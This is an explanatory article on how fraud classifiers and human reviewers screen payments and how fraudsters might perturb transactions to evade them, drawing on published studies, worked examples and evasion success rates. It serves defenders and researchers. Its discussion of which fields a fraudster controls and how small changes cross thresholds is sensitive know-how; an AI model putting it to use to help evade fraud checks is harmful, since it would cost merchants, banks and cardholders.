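# Adversarial robustness of fraud classifiers and human review of flagged transactions

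## How do a fraud classifier and human reviewers divide the work?

Banks, card processors and online shops must decide, often while the customer waits, whether a payment is genuine. Many use a fraud classifier, a statistical model that learns from past transactions with known outcomes and estimates how likely a new one is to be fraudulent. The business approves or declines the payment based on that estimate, or sends it to a human reviewer if the estimate is inconclusive. A fraudster who can work out what lowers the estimate can change the next attempt accordingly. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's decisions stay correct when fraudsters make such changes. The harm from a wrong estimate depends partly on the human reviewers.

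The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compile fraud data from payment firms across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts the value of fraudulent payments in 2024 at €4.2 billion, 17% more than in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the total value of payments that year. Fraud is therefore costly overall but rare among individual payments, and its rarity affects both how people build fraud classifiers and how they should judge them.

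### From data fields to a score

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a working system at a large online merchant whose name they withhold. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, ran experiments with the merchant's reviewers, using data from 231,362 transactions of autumn 2019. Suppose that a customer of this merchant orders headphones for $240 and asks for delivery to an address other than the card's billing address. (The order is invented, the system is real.)

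The order reaches the system as a record of the amount, the names and addresses, the item, the email address and the device, which a processing step turns into numbers. Much of what the classifier uses comes from outside the order. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that fraud detection usually relies on aggregated features, which combine several transactions to capture a customer's habits. One example would be how often someone used the card in the past day. A $240 purchase can therefore look ordinary on one card and odd on another.

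The merchant's classifier is a random forest, one of the two common kinds of tree ensemble. A single decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the fields (is the amount above $200? is the account less than a month old?) and ends in an estimate of the risk. One tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest averages many trees, each of which learns from a different random sample of the records and chooses among random subsets of the fields. Gradient boosting, the other kind, adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Both methods suit payment records, which mix amounts, categories and counts on unrelated scales, because a tree only needs a cut-off within each field. Trees also pick up combinations of fields. For example, a new delivery address may mean little unless the device is also new. In *Adversarial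 Attacks for Tabular Data*, a study from Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) report that tree ensembles, particularly a form of gradient boosting, are commonly used on tables where one class is rare because they have proved effective there.

The forest gives the headphones order a score, its estimate of how likely the order is to be fraudulent. The merchant scales its scores from 0 to 1000 and has set two thresholds, at 500 and 617. The system automatically approves transactions that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and automatically declines those above 617 (3.2%). Transactions in between are in the review band and go to a person. If the headphones order scores 540, the system raises a flag, the signal that a transaction needs review or should be declined, and sends the order to a reviewer (many studies use the term "fraud analyst").

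Rules specific to this client also send some transactions with scores outside the band to review. These make up 6.2% of the dataset, so subtracting the two automatic shares from the total does not give the share that people review.

### What reviewers see and what their errors cost

The reviewer who opens the headphones order sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the approximate location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. Reviewers at the merchant told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they try to build a mental picture of the transaction from these details. They can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does further research or contacts the customer to ask whether they made the purchase. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time.

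Reviewers need to be fast as well as correct, and the balance between the two changes. They say that managers often tell them the current goal, and that the required pace around Black Friday may differ from that of an ordinary week. Some reviewers specialise in high-value orders or in a particular region.

If the reviewer approves the headphones order and it turns out to be fraudulent, the error is a false negative. The real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back, while the merchant loses the goods and pays the card processor a surcharge. Over time, fraudsters who find the checks lax come back, and processors penalise merchants with high fraud rates. If the reviewer declines a genuine order, the error is a false positive. The merchant loses little if the customer pays with another card, but the customer may instead abandon the purchase or stop using the shop.

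Amarasinghe and colleagues turned this into money. They set the cost of a false negative at three times the value of the transaction. For a false positive the cost, as a multiple of that value, is

β + δλ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

where β is the probability of losing the sale, δ the probability of losing the customer for good, and λ the customer's expected later business in multiples of the current order. For the headphones, a missed fraud costs $720 and a wrong decline $192. An escalation costs ten minutes, and the calculation treats its outcome as always correct, which is a simplification.

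The researchers based these coefficients partly on measurement and partly on judgement. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, and the researchers used this rate to estimate λ over several years. They based the factor of three for missed fraud and the low value of δ on conversations with the reviewers. They could not determine β from the data, so they treated losing the sale and keeping it as equally likely. Another merchant, such as one with thin margins or fickle customers, could reasonably arrive at quite different costs.

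### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The EBA and ECB count about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion card payments in 2024, or 0.015%. For remote card payments, mostly online purchases, the share is higher, at 0.068%, or 680 in a million. The table compares approving all of a million remote payments with using a classifier that flags 5,510 of them. The number of frauds comes from the official rate, and the classifier's results are invented.

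| | Approve everything | Use the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 0 | 510 |
| Fraudulent, approved | 680 | 170 |
| Legitimate, flagged | 0 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate, approved | 999,320 | 994,320 |
| Accuracy | 99.93% | 99.48% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% |
| Precision | undefined | 9.3% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0.5% |

Approving every transaction catches no fraud but has higher accuracy than using the classifier. The classifier stops three in four frauds, but accuracy counts every error equally, so its 5,000 false alarms outweigh the 510 frauds it catches.

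The other measures in the table separate the kinds of error that accuracy combines. Recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the classifier flags, here 510 of 680. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, 510 of 5,510. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the classifier flags, 5,000 of 999,320, or 0.5%. Precision is usually more informative than the false positive rate for a review team. Legitimate transactions far outnumber fraudulent ones, so even at a 0.5% false positive rate, reviewers see nearly ten legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one.

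Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually reduces precision because the classifier flags more legitimate payments along with the fraudulent ones. The precision-recall curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under it, the PR-AUC, summarizes how well the classifier ranks fraudulent transactions above legitimate ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.00068 in the example. A PR-AUC of 0.3 would therefore be poor on balanced data but can be a strong result here. However, the measure averages over thresholds that no business would choose, and it ignores the size of each payment.

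The official rate counts only payments that went through, so a classifier that also screens attempts stopped by a bank or merchant will handle a somewhat higher share of fraud. The conclusion about accuracy does not depend on the exact figure. Even in the merchant's review band, where Amarasinghe and colleagues found that about 15% of transactions were fraudulent, a reviewer who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time.

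### Why thresholds often lie far below 0.5

Scores run from 0 to 1, and fraud becomes more likely than not at 0.5. Cartella and colleagues observe that fraud teams typically set the threshold much lower, because a model that learns from data with very few frauds gives almost every new transaction a very low score. The table shows about 1,470 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, so a pattern has to be about 1,470 times as common among frauds as among legitimate payments before an accurate estimate reaches 0.5. Few patterns are that distinctive, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would let through a great many payments that were hundreds of times riskier than average.

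Costs also favour a low threshold. If p is the probability of fraud, approving an order costs 3p times its value on average and declining it costs 0.8(1 − p) times its value, using the merchant's coefficients. The two are equal at p = 0.8/3.8, or about 0.21, and above that point declining is cheaper, even for orders that are probably genuine. The break-even is sensitive to the coefficients, which are judgements. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried a range of other values for each coefficient, and the extremes of those ranges give break-evens from about 0.05 to about 0.62. The threshold is therefore usually low but not always, and it also depends on how many people are available for review.

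A scaled score is not necessarily a probability, so the merchant's lower threshold of 500 out of 1000 may not be the exception it appears to be. If 500 meant an even chance of fraud, at least half of the orders in the review band should be fraudulent, but the actual share was about 15%. Teams can also raise all the scores by training the model on extra copies of fraudulent records. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often transactions near it turn out to be fraud.

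The 15% fraud rate also helps explain why the merchant pays people to review this band. If fraudulent and genuine orders have similar values, approving the whole band would cost about 45 cents per dollar of orders (0.15 × 3), and declining the whole band would cost about 68 cents (0.85 × 0.8). Either policy is expensive, so a reviewer who can tell fraudulent orders from genuine ones even moderately well may be worth the wages. Assigning reviewers to this band also means that they spend most of their day on the orders where the classifier helps least.

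### Adversarial examples, robustness and stability

A fraudster may also change a transaction on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it. An input changed this way is an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. The idea comes largely from image recognition, where altering a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In Cartella and colleagues' definition for payments, the attacker starts with a fraudulent transaction t that the model correctly labels as fraud and looks for a perturbation p such that the model labels t + p as legitimate. With a threshold τ, the perturbation must lower the score from above τ to τ or below.

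Attacks on fraud classifiers usually involve evasion, which means getting a fraudulent transaction scored below the threshold that would have caught it. Attackers could also tamper with the training data, but Lunghi and colleagues consider this much less practical because outsiders generally have no access to the data, and even a large group of fraudsters could hardly submit enough transactions to shift a model that learns from millions.

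With two thresholds, a fraudulent order can evade the system partly or fully. An order at the merchant whose score drops from 650 to 600 avoids automatic decline but still has to get past a reviewer. A drop from 510 to 490 is much smaller, but it lets the order avoid review as well.

Robustness is the degree to which decisions stay correct under perturbations of a stated size or cost. The limit is essential because an attacker who may change everything about a fraudulent order can turn it into a copy of a genuine one. A meaningful claim would be that, if an attacker may alter at most two fields, a classifier still catches nine in ten of the frauds it caught before.

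Stability is the degree to which a decision stays the same, right or wrong, when the input or the model changes slightly. A system that approves every payment is perfectly stable but catches no fraud. If a trivial edit to the delivery address makes the system catch a fraud it had missed, the decision was unstable, but the change corrected an error. Decisions can also be unstable without an attacker. If a genuine order scores 505 under this month's model and 495 after the next retraining, it moves from human review to automatic approval, even though the customer has done nothing differently.

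## How can a small change to a transaction flip the decision?

A decision flips when a change to the transaction moves its score across a threshold. The size of the change needed depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how strongly the score responds to the changed fields. For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact size.

### Distance to the threshold for a linear score

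A linear classifier such as logistic regression multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results. The sum can be any number, so the model treats it as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. For a score s, fields x₁ to xₘ, weights w₁ to wₘ and a constant b:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ

The threshold τ also has log-odds. The gap between the two is

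g = ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))

A perturbation that adds pᵢ to each field xᵢ changes the log-odds by w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ, and the decision flips once this total reaches −g. The smallest perturbation that does so depends on how one measures size. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the shortest route moves each field in proportion to its weight, and its length is the gap divided by the norm of the weights:

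g / √(w₁² + … + wₘ²)

Alternatively, every field may move by up to the same small amount ε. The most effective perturbation then moves each field by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. This reduces the log-odds by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|), so the smallest sufficient ε is

g / (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

Both formulas require the fields to share a scale, so researchers usually standardise each field. A change of 0.1 then means a tenth of that field's standard deviation.

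Cartella and colleagues attacked a model that screened German loan applications, which they used as a stand-in for fraud. The model's threshold was 0.192, and changing a single field lowered one application's score from 0.275 to 0.127. In log-odds, the score fell from −0.97 to −1.93, about twice the drop of roughly 0.47 needed to cross the threshold at −1.44.

Their model was a tree ensemble, but suppose a linear model had given the same score of 0.275 and its absolute weights summed to 4.7. Moving every standardised field by 0.1 standard deviations would then flip the decision. If the model had 47 fields with a weight of 0.1 each, an attacker who could change only one would have to move it by 4.7 standard deviations, which would probably look absurd. Spreading the same total effect over all the fields would leave each one looking ordinary. An attacker who controlled only half of the total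 weight would have to move each of their fields by 0.2 standard deviations.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If each of the 47 fields moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the log-odds would typically change by about 0.07, far less than 0.47. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect network intrusions, included a control of this kind, in which random changes altered the detection rate by at most a few percentage points. A classifier can therefore tolerate everyday noise in its data and still be easy to evade deliberately.

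### Why the threshold belongs in the test

The gap g depends on the threshold the business uses, so an attack that aims at a different threshold tests the wrong distance. Cartella and colleagues had this problem with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks, most of them designed for images. The unmodified software treated an attack as successful once the score fell below 0.5. When the researchers tried three of its attacks on their loan model, the success rate of each rose from 0% to 100% after they switched to the true threshold of 0.192.

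The result was zero because the unmodified software treats 0.5 as the threshold. An application that scores 0.275 is already below that, so the software leaves it unchanged. For an application that scores 0.8, the attacks look for a successful record close to the original and tend to stop just under 0.5. That is still about 1.44 in log-odds above the real threshold, roughly three times the gap in the worked example. One of the attacks, ZOO, which makes small trial changes to estimate how the score responds to each field, needed another change. Its objective compared the probability of fraud with the probability of no fraud, which are equal at 0.5. The researchers replaced that objective with the score minus the threshold.

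The two tests used the same classifier and differed only in the attacker's target, yet an auditor who ran only the unmodified software could have reported that the classifier was perfectly robust. If the system has a review band, the test report should also state which of the two thresholds the attacker aimed for.

The attacks kept changes small where possible but had no fixed limit on their size. The 100% success rate therefore shows that each of the 82 risky applications the model had caught in the test data had some version that evaded it, but some of those versions may have required large changes. The researchers had far less success against a production system.

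The threshold affects how hard the model is to evade. At 0.5, the loan model caught 38.1% of the bad loans in the validation data, with a precision of 66.6%. At 0.192, it caught 95.2%, with a precision of 42.6%. Lowering the threshold makes applications that were already above it harder to get approved. But of the applications caught, the new ones have scores closest to the new threshold.

### Why tree ensembles respond in jumps

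The linear formulas do not apply to the tree ensembles that many fraud teams use. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that each question in a tree compares one field with a fixed split value, and the answers lead to a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting adds up the leaf numbers from all the trees and converts the sum into a probability, as logistic regression does with log-odds. The leaf numbers stay the same until some field crosses a split, so the score is a step function that stays flat over a range of inputs and then jumps up or down.

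A toy model with three trees shows the effect. It uses the threshold of 0.192 and the headphones order from the previous section, for $240, placed from an account that is 12 days old on a card with another order in the past day. The trees are invented:

- Tree 1 gives −0.70 if the amount is below $235 and −0.40 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −0.60 if the account is at least 30 days old. For newer accounts it gives −0.50 if the amount is below $235 and −0.20 otherwise.
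- Tree 3 gives −0.60 if the card had no other order in the past day. If it had one, the tree gives −0.55 for an amount below $235 and −0.30 otherwise.

| Version of the order | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240, account 12 days old | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0.289 | flag |
| $2,400, account 12 days old | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0.289 | flag |
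| $240, account 29 days old | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0.289 | flag |
| $240, account 30 days old | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −1.30 | 0.214 | flag |
| $234, account 12 days old | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −1.75 | 0.148 | approve |

Taking $6 off the price changes the output of all three trees and flips the decision. Making the order ten times as expensive changes none of them, because no tree has a split above $235. Waiting 17 days also changes none, and waiting 18 changes only one, which is not enough to flip the decision. A real ensemble may have hundreds of trees, and many of them could split the same field at the same or nearly the same value.

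The steps can go in different directions. Suppose a fourth tree added 0.90 for amounts below $233 and nothing otherwise. The model would flag the order at $230 and at $240 but approve it at $234. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this a glitch, which occurs when two nearby inputs that differ in one field get the same decision but an input between them gets the opposite one. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined. A fraud team that checked only a few amounts could easily miss a glitch.

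Any classifier that both approves and declines transactions must have a decision boundary, so a flip after a small change is not always a fault. Chandra and colleagues took a published tree model, searched around 2,200 test records for nearby inputs with a different decision, and found 258 cases. In 35 of them, the training data contained neighbouring records with different labels, so a boundary was expected there. In 137, the neighbouring training records all had the same label, which suggests that the model placed a boundary there without support from the data. The remaining 86 had too few neighbours to tell.

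Flat steps also make robustness tests less reliable. An attack such as ZOO changes a field slightly and uses the change in score to choose a direction, but within a step the score stays the same. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured this on classifiers for phishing addresses and network attacks, averaging accuracy over perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations per field. Under ZOO, a gradient-boosting model for phishing had an average accuracy of 0.98, almost the same as with no attack, and giving ZOO ten times as many iterations made no difference. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, the model averaged 0.36. The gap is large enough to matter even though these are single runs on 300 records and many of the perturbed records could not describe a real web address, since most of the phishing fields take only two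 or three values.

However, the ZOO attack succeeded every time against Cartella and colleagues' gradient-boosting model once the threshold was set correctly. The difference is probably due to step size. Rajhans and Khawarev capped how far each field could move, while Cartella and colleagues set no cap and let the attack swap one category for another, a change large enough to cross a split in the model.

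Finding the smallest change that flips the decision gives a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned the trees' splits into a set of equations and inequalities that an optimisation program can solve exactly. This search can also prove that no smaller change would work. It is slow because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large ensemble. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), the exact search took 375 seconds per image on a model that recognises handwritten digits, while an approximate attack took 0.237 seconds. The approximate attack found changes about twice as large as necessary, so it would make the model look about twice as robust as it was.

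Exact search has produced very different results on different data. Kantchelian and colleagues found both boosted trees and random forests extremely easy to evade on handwritten digits. When the intrusion study applied the same method, its random forest and gradient-boosting models still detected over 99% of perturbed attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.5, and the exact search confirmed that faster attack methods had not missed stronger attacks. The output of these models is a step function, so their robustness depends on how far most fraudulent records are from the edges of the steps. Results on digits and network traffic don't show where payments fall, so a fraud team has to test its own model on its own data.

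### What counts as small

The distances so far compare rows of numbers. This is a reasonable way to define a small change to an image, because a picture whose pixel values barely change still shows the same thing. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that a small change to a row in a table can change what the row means. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters one field, but the applicant's situation is then different, and a lender would have good reason to decide differently.

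Cartella and colleagues' one-field example has the same problem. The attack changed the status of the applicant's checking account from code A12 to code A14. The usual documentation, which is unreliable, defines A12 as a balance from 0 to under 200 Deutsche Mark and A14 as no checking account. The notes to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, warn of "severe errors in the coding information" in the popular version. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that one of these errors reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appeared to be German.

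A German code list for the same data, the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, gives quite different meanings. Code 2 means the account is empty or overdrawn, and code 4 means it holds at least 200 Deutsche Mark or has received a salary for at least a year. If A12 and A14 correspond to codes 2 and 4, as their order suggests, the attack changed an applicant with no money in the account into one with savings or a steady wage.

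The list also shows how the loans turned out. About 39% of borrowers with code 2 failed to repay as agreed, against about 12% of those with code 4. The odds of a bad loan differ by a factor of almost five, whereas the model's estimated odds fell by a factor of only 2.6. On this reading, the edit was not trivial, because it changed information that would have mattered if it were true. The bank could also have checked this field, which describes the applicant's account at that same bank. Cartella and colleagues barred their attacks from changing age or credit history but allowed them to change this field.

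The researchers used loans as a stand-in for fraud. Their data cover 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, and they treated the 300 that went bad as frauds. This matters because changing a borrower's finances can change how risky the loan is, and so change the correct decision, whereas a payment with a stolen card remains fraudulent whatever the amount or delivery address. The fraudster is limited by whether the altered payment is still worth making. Ordering headphones for $234 instead of $240 makes little difference to the fraudster, but sending them to the cardholder's own address, which also changes one field, would normally mean losing the goods. Cartella and colleagues say they obtained similar results on a public set of online payments and on a confidential dataset, but they give no details that would allow a comparison.

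For fraud, the effort or money a change requires from the attacker is therefore often a better measure of its size than the number of fields changed or the numerical distance. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) chose their measure with this in mind in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*. They studied a classifier used by Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, to detect fake purchases meant to make a seller's goods appear popular. Its fields include counts of how often a shopper interacted with each product category, typically over 30 days, and an attacker can inflate these counts with automated browsing.

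Guo and colleagues limited the total number of added interactions, which roughly tracks the attacker's effort. In other tests, they limited the Euclidean distance. Limiting the number of changed fields would still allow unlimited visits to one category. Limiting the change in each field would still allow an extra visit to every category, which would produce a shopper who browses everything, while real shoppers visit only a few categories.

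Such a natural unit is rare. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) mostly let each standardised field change by up to 0.1 in *FraudBench*, a set of robustness tests on financial data. This is the same step as in the linear example. They describe the limit as a stress test, not a full model of how difficult an attack is. A tenth of a standard deviation may be a few dollars in one field and a month of account history in another, and these changes are not equally hard for a fraudster to make.

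A change can also be small in the sense that a reviewer is unlikely to notice it. Cartella and colleagues designed their attacks to favor such changes by penalizing changes more heavily in the 10 of 20 fields they assumed people would check. In one attack, this reduced the number of those fields altered across all the applications from 592 to 214. But they did not test the assumption by showing the altered applications to anyone.

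Dyrmishi and colleagues add that people may notice when fields conflict, even if each value looks normal. They may miss a slightly higher income unless it no longer fits the applicant's job or declared expenses. The merchant's reviewers try to form a picture of the whole order, so they might likewise overlook a large change that fits the rest of the record but notice a tiny one that doesn't.

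## What can a fraudster change, and how often has evasion succeeded in tests?

A small change to a record is a threat only if a fraudster could make it. Before testing a classifier, researchers therefore specify an attacker model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. For attacks that don't involve tampering with the training data, an attacker model for payments must specify which fields the attacker can influence, which altered records could occur in practice, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and how many attempts the attacker can make. Success rates depend so heavily on these assumptions that a fraud team can learn very little from a rate quoted without them.

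### Mutable fields

A field is mutable if the attacker can influence it. In the headphones order, the fraudster chooses the item, the amount, the delivery address, the email address and the device, but cannot change the card's past payments, which the bank has already recorded. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the fields of a card payment into three groups: those the attacker sets, such as the amount; those the attacker may know but cannot change, such as fixed properties of the card; and those the attacker neither sets nor sees, such as the history of the card or of the shop's payment terminal.

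One study tested how much an attacker's success depends on controlling the transaction histories of the customer and the terminal. It used simulated card payments and a random forest that missed 18% of the simulated frauds when there was no attack. One of the attacks imitated genuine payments by drawing values at random from a statistical summary of them. The best version got past the forest 86% of the time when it could set every field, but only 26% of the time when it could not control the histories. That was 8 percentage points above the forest's miss rate without an attack. The amount of data the attacker had mattered much less, since a sample of 1,000 payments worked about as well as the whole training set.

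Whoever designs a test has to decide which fields the attacker can change, and can easily get this wrong. If the test lets the attacker edit the bank's own records, the classifier will look weaker than it is. It will look stronger than it is if the attacker can't change the email address.

### Why spending history moves only through real payments

A fraudster can change a value such as "average payment over the past 30 days" only by making more payments, because the bank calculates it from actual payments.

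Suppose that a stolen card has 18 payments in the past 30 days, worth $900, or $50 on average. The $240 headphones cost 4.8 times the average. If the classifier flagged payments above three times the average, the fraudster would have to raise the average to $80. That would take eight extra payments of $150, or $1,200 of additional fraud for one $240 order. The classifier would also score each extra payment, and the cardholder might notice any of them. The payments would also raise the month's count from 18 to 26 and its total from $900 to $2,100, and the classifier may use both of those fields.

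Attacks designed for images edit the finished row of numbers, not the payments behind it. Such an attack might raise the average to $80 while leaving the count at 18 and the total at $900, a combination that no set of payments can produce. This record is not feasible, meaning that it breaks the rules real records obey. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, point out that an attacker would have to work backwards from the edited row to real payments that produce it, and that often no such payments exist.

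The researchers also tested attacks that assume an insider can write directly to the bank's processed data. Two of the three standard attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time against the neural network they were computed on. Only 16% of the resulting records were also misclassified by a random forest trained on the same data, and the attacks had to change some fields a great deal.

Simpler feasibility rules seem to hinder an attacker less. In the loan tests by Cartella and colleagues, 48% of the values produced by one attack and 87% of those produced by another were impossible. For example, a yes-or-no field might hold a fraction, or a count might be negative. The researchers then changed every impossible value to a valid one, allowed exactly one category per field, and barred changes to four fields. All three attacks still succeeded on every application. But these corrections apply to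 one field at a time, so they would not catch a total that disagrees with the count and the average.

### Knowledge of the model and the number of attempts

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole model, black-box if the attacker knows nothing of its inner workings, and grey-box if the attacker knows something in between. An attacker without full knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data and find changes that fool it, hoping that they also fool the real classifier. If they do, the attack is said to transfer. Alternatively, the attacker can learn from the real classifier's responses.

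In the FRAUD-RLA tests, Lunghi and colleagues assume that a fraudster may know roughly how a bank builds its fields but not the trained model's weights, which change over time. A skilled attacker might get the weights too, for example by deceiving an employee, but the researchers doubt that anyone could do this often enough to threaten the whole system.

Payments differ from images even more in how many attempts an attacker gets. Someone attacking an image classifier may be able to test thousands of pictures before the real attack, but a fraudster has to test with real payments, and a failed one can get the card blocked. The fraudster therefore has to choose between trying a new pattern, which may work better, and repeating what already works before the cards run out or the bank retrains its model.

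Someone attacking an image classifier usually needs the picture to look unchanged. A fraudster has more freedom in this respect because nobody looks at a payment that the system approves automatically, so an order can look strange as long as its score is low enough. If a person might see the order, the fraudster can avoid changing the fields that reviewers usually check.

### When evasion pays

The limits on numerical distance that Zeng and colleagues mostly used in FraudBench do not say whether an attack would be worth the trouble. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure changes in money instead. They give each change to a field a price and add the prices up to get the cost c of an altered transaction. If the transaction succeeds, the attacker gains g, and the profit is

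u = g − c

They distinguish attackers with a fixed budget, who will spend up to, say, $30 on any transaction, from attackers who spend more when the potential gain is larger and go ahead only if u reaches some minimum.

For IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online transactions, they assumed that changing the device type costs the attacker 10 cents, the email domain 20 cents and the payment card type $20. They counted the transaction amount as the attacker's gain. Changing all three fields of the headphones order would therefore cost $20.30 and leave a profit of $219.70. The same changes to a $15 order would lose the attacker $5.30, so the attacker would have to change only the email domain and device, or give up.

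They attacked three kinds of model: logistic regression, gradient boosting and a neural network for tables. With a budget of $10 per transaction, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on average, and with $30, 57% of the time. A budget of $10 does not stretch to a different card, so the 45% came entirely from changes to the email domain and device, which cost at most 30 cents together. Requiring the cost to stay below the transaction amount gave 56%, presumably because most transactions were worth more than $20.30. (One figure is puzzling. With no limit on spending the success rate was 68%, although a budget of $30 already pays for every change the attacker could make.)

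Success rates varied widely around that average. The attack succeeded almost every time against the neural network, but at least 50 percentage points less often against logistic regression. These results don't transfer directly to a production system, because the models classified only about 76% of test records correctly, and logistic regression only 62%, where guessing would have got 50%.

Requiring attacks to be profitable reduces their success more when changes are expensive. Kireev and colleagues also attacked models that detect automated Twitter accounts, using an account's number of followers as a stand-in for the gain in dollars. An attacker willing to spend $1,000 on any account succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 22% when the cost had to stay below the gain.

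These calculations leave out the price of failure. The simulated attacker could ask the classifier for the exact score of any record, thousands of times if necessary, and paid only for the version it finally used. Suppose instead that the fraudster has to gamble. The headphones would resell for $120, each attempt uses up a $20 card and 30 cents of other changes, and the altered order gets through with probability q. An attempt is worthwhile on average if

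120q > 20.30

so q must exceed about 17%. With a 26% chance of success the fraudster would make about $11 per attempt. For an item that resells for $25, q would have to exceed 81%. The same classifier might therefore deter fraud on cheap goods and leave fraud on expensive goods profitable.

Defenders rarely know an attacker's real costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on those costs is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one who pays more for the same changes.

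### Tests on public and simulated data

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with complete knowledge of the model. They trained a logistic regression on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack changed every field by the same amount in whichever direction lowered the score, as in the linear example of the previous section. With changes of 2.2, recall fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded the logistic regression, 34 also evaded a random forest trained on the same data.

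The 94% transfer rate counts only frauds that had already fooled the first model. The logistic regression had originally caught about 90 frauds in the test data, so the 34 are about four in ten of those. The random forest's results without an attack are inconsistent. One table gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%, and another implies the reverse.

More seriously, nobody can tell whether the altered payments could exist. To protect customers, the publishers of the data had replaced every field except the time and the amount with 28 anonymous components, each a blend of many original fields. In the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues show in full, all 28 components move by about 2.2, and one goes from almost zero to −2.2. A fraudster cannot directly adjust these components. The result shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but not that a fraudster could exploit this.

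The test may also understate the model's weakness. Recall stopped falling at 56%, however large the step. On a linear score, a bigger step in the right direction always lowers the log-odds further, so a large enough step should flip every fraud. This conflicts with Fok and colleagues' suggestion that very large changes may push frauds so far from their original values that they no longer affect the decision. Another possible explanation is a numerical fault. If a fraud's score is so high that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the attack computes a gradient of zero and leaves the record unchanged.

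Lunghi and colleagues assumed an attacker whose position is closer to a real fraudster's. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Each attempt is a new payment, and the reward is 1 if the system accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker starts with no data and never sees a score. The simulated system combines a classifier with a rule that rejects any payment with a field among the most extreme 10% of values in the training data. The table gives the results on simulated payments, with the best imitation attack for comparison.

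| Classifier | Fields the attacker sets | Success over first 300 attempts | Success over first 4,000 attempts | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | All except customer and terminal history | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | All except customer and terminal history | 80% | 97% | 33% |

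Without an attack, the forest caught 82% of fraud and the neural network 81%. Their performance differed greatly against a learning attacker who could not change the histories, but a fraud team that compared them only on recall without an attack would have had little reason to prefer the forest.

The forest's advantage was smaller on the public card data that Fok and colleagues also used. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the fields and could see but not change another half, the learning attack succeeded against the forest 69% of the time over 4,000 attempts, compared with 35% for the imitation attack. Because the components are anonymous, Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled, so this result has the same feasibility problem as Fok and colleagues' result.

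The number of cards an attacker loses depends on both the number of attempts and the success rate, because in the attacker model a blocked payment also blocks the card. Over 4,000 attempts at 28% success, the attacker would lose about 2,900 cards, and the learning attack would have gained almost nothing over simple imitation. Against the neural network, the attacker would lose only about 60 cards over 300 attempts at 80% success.

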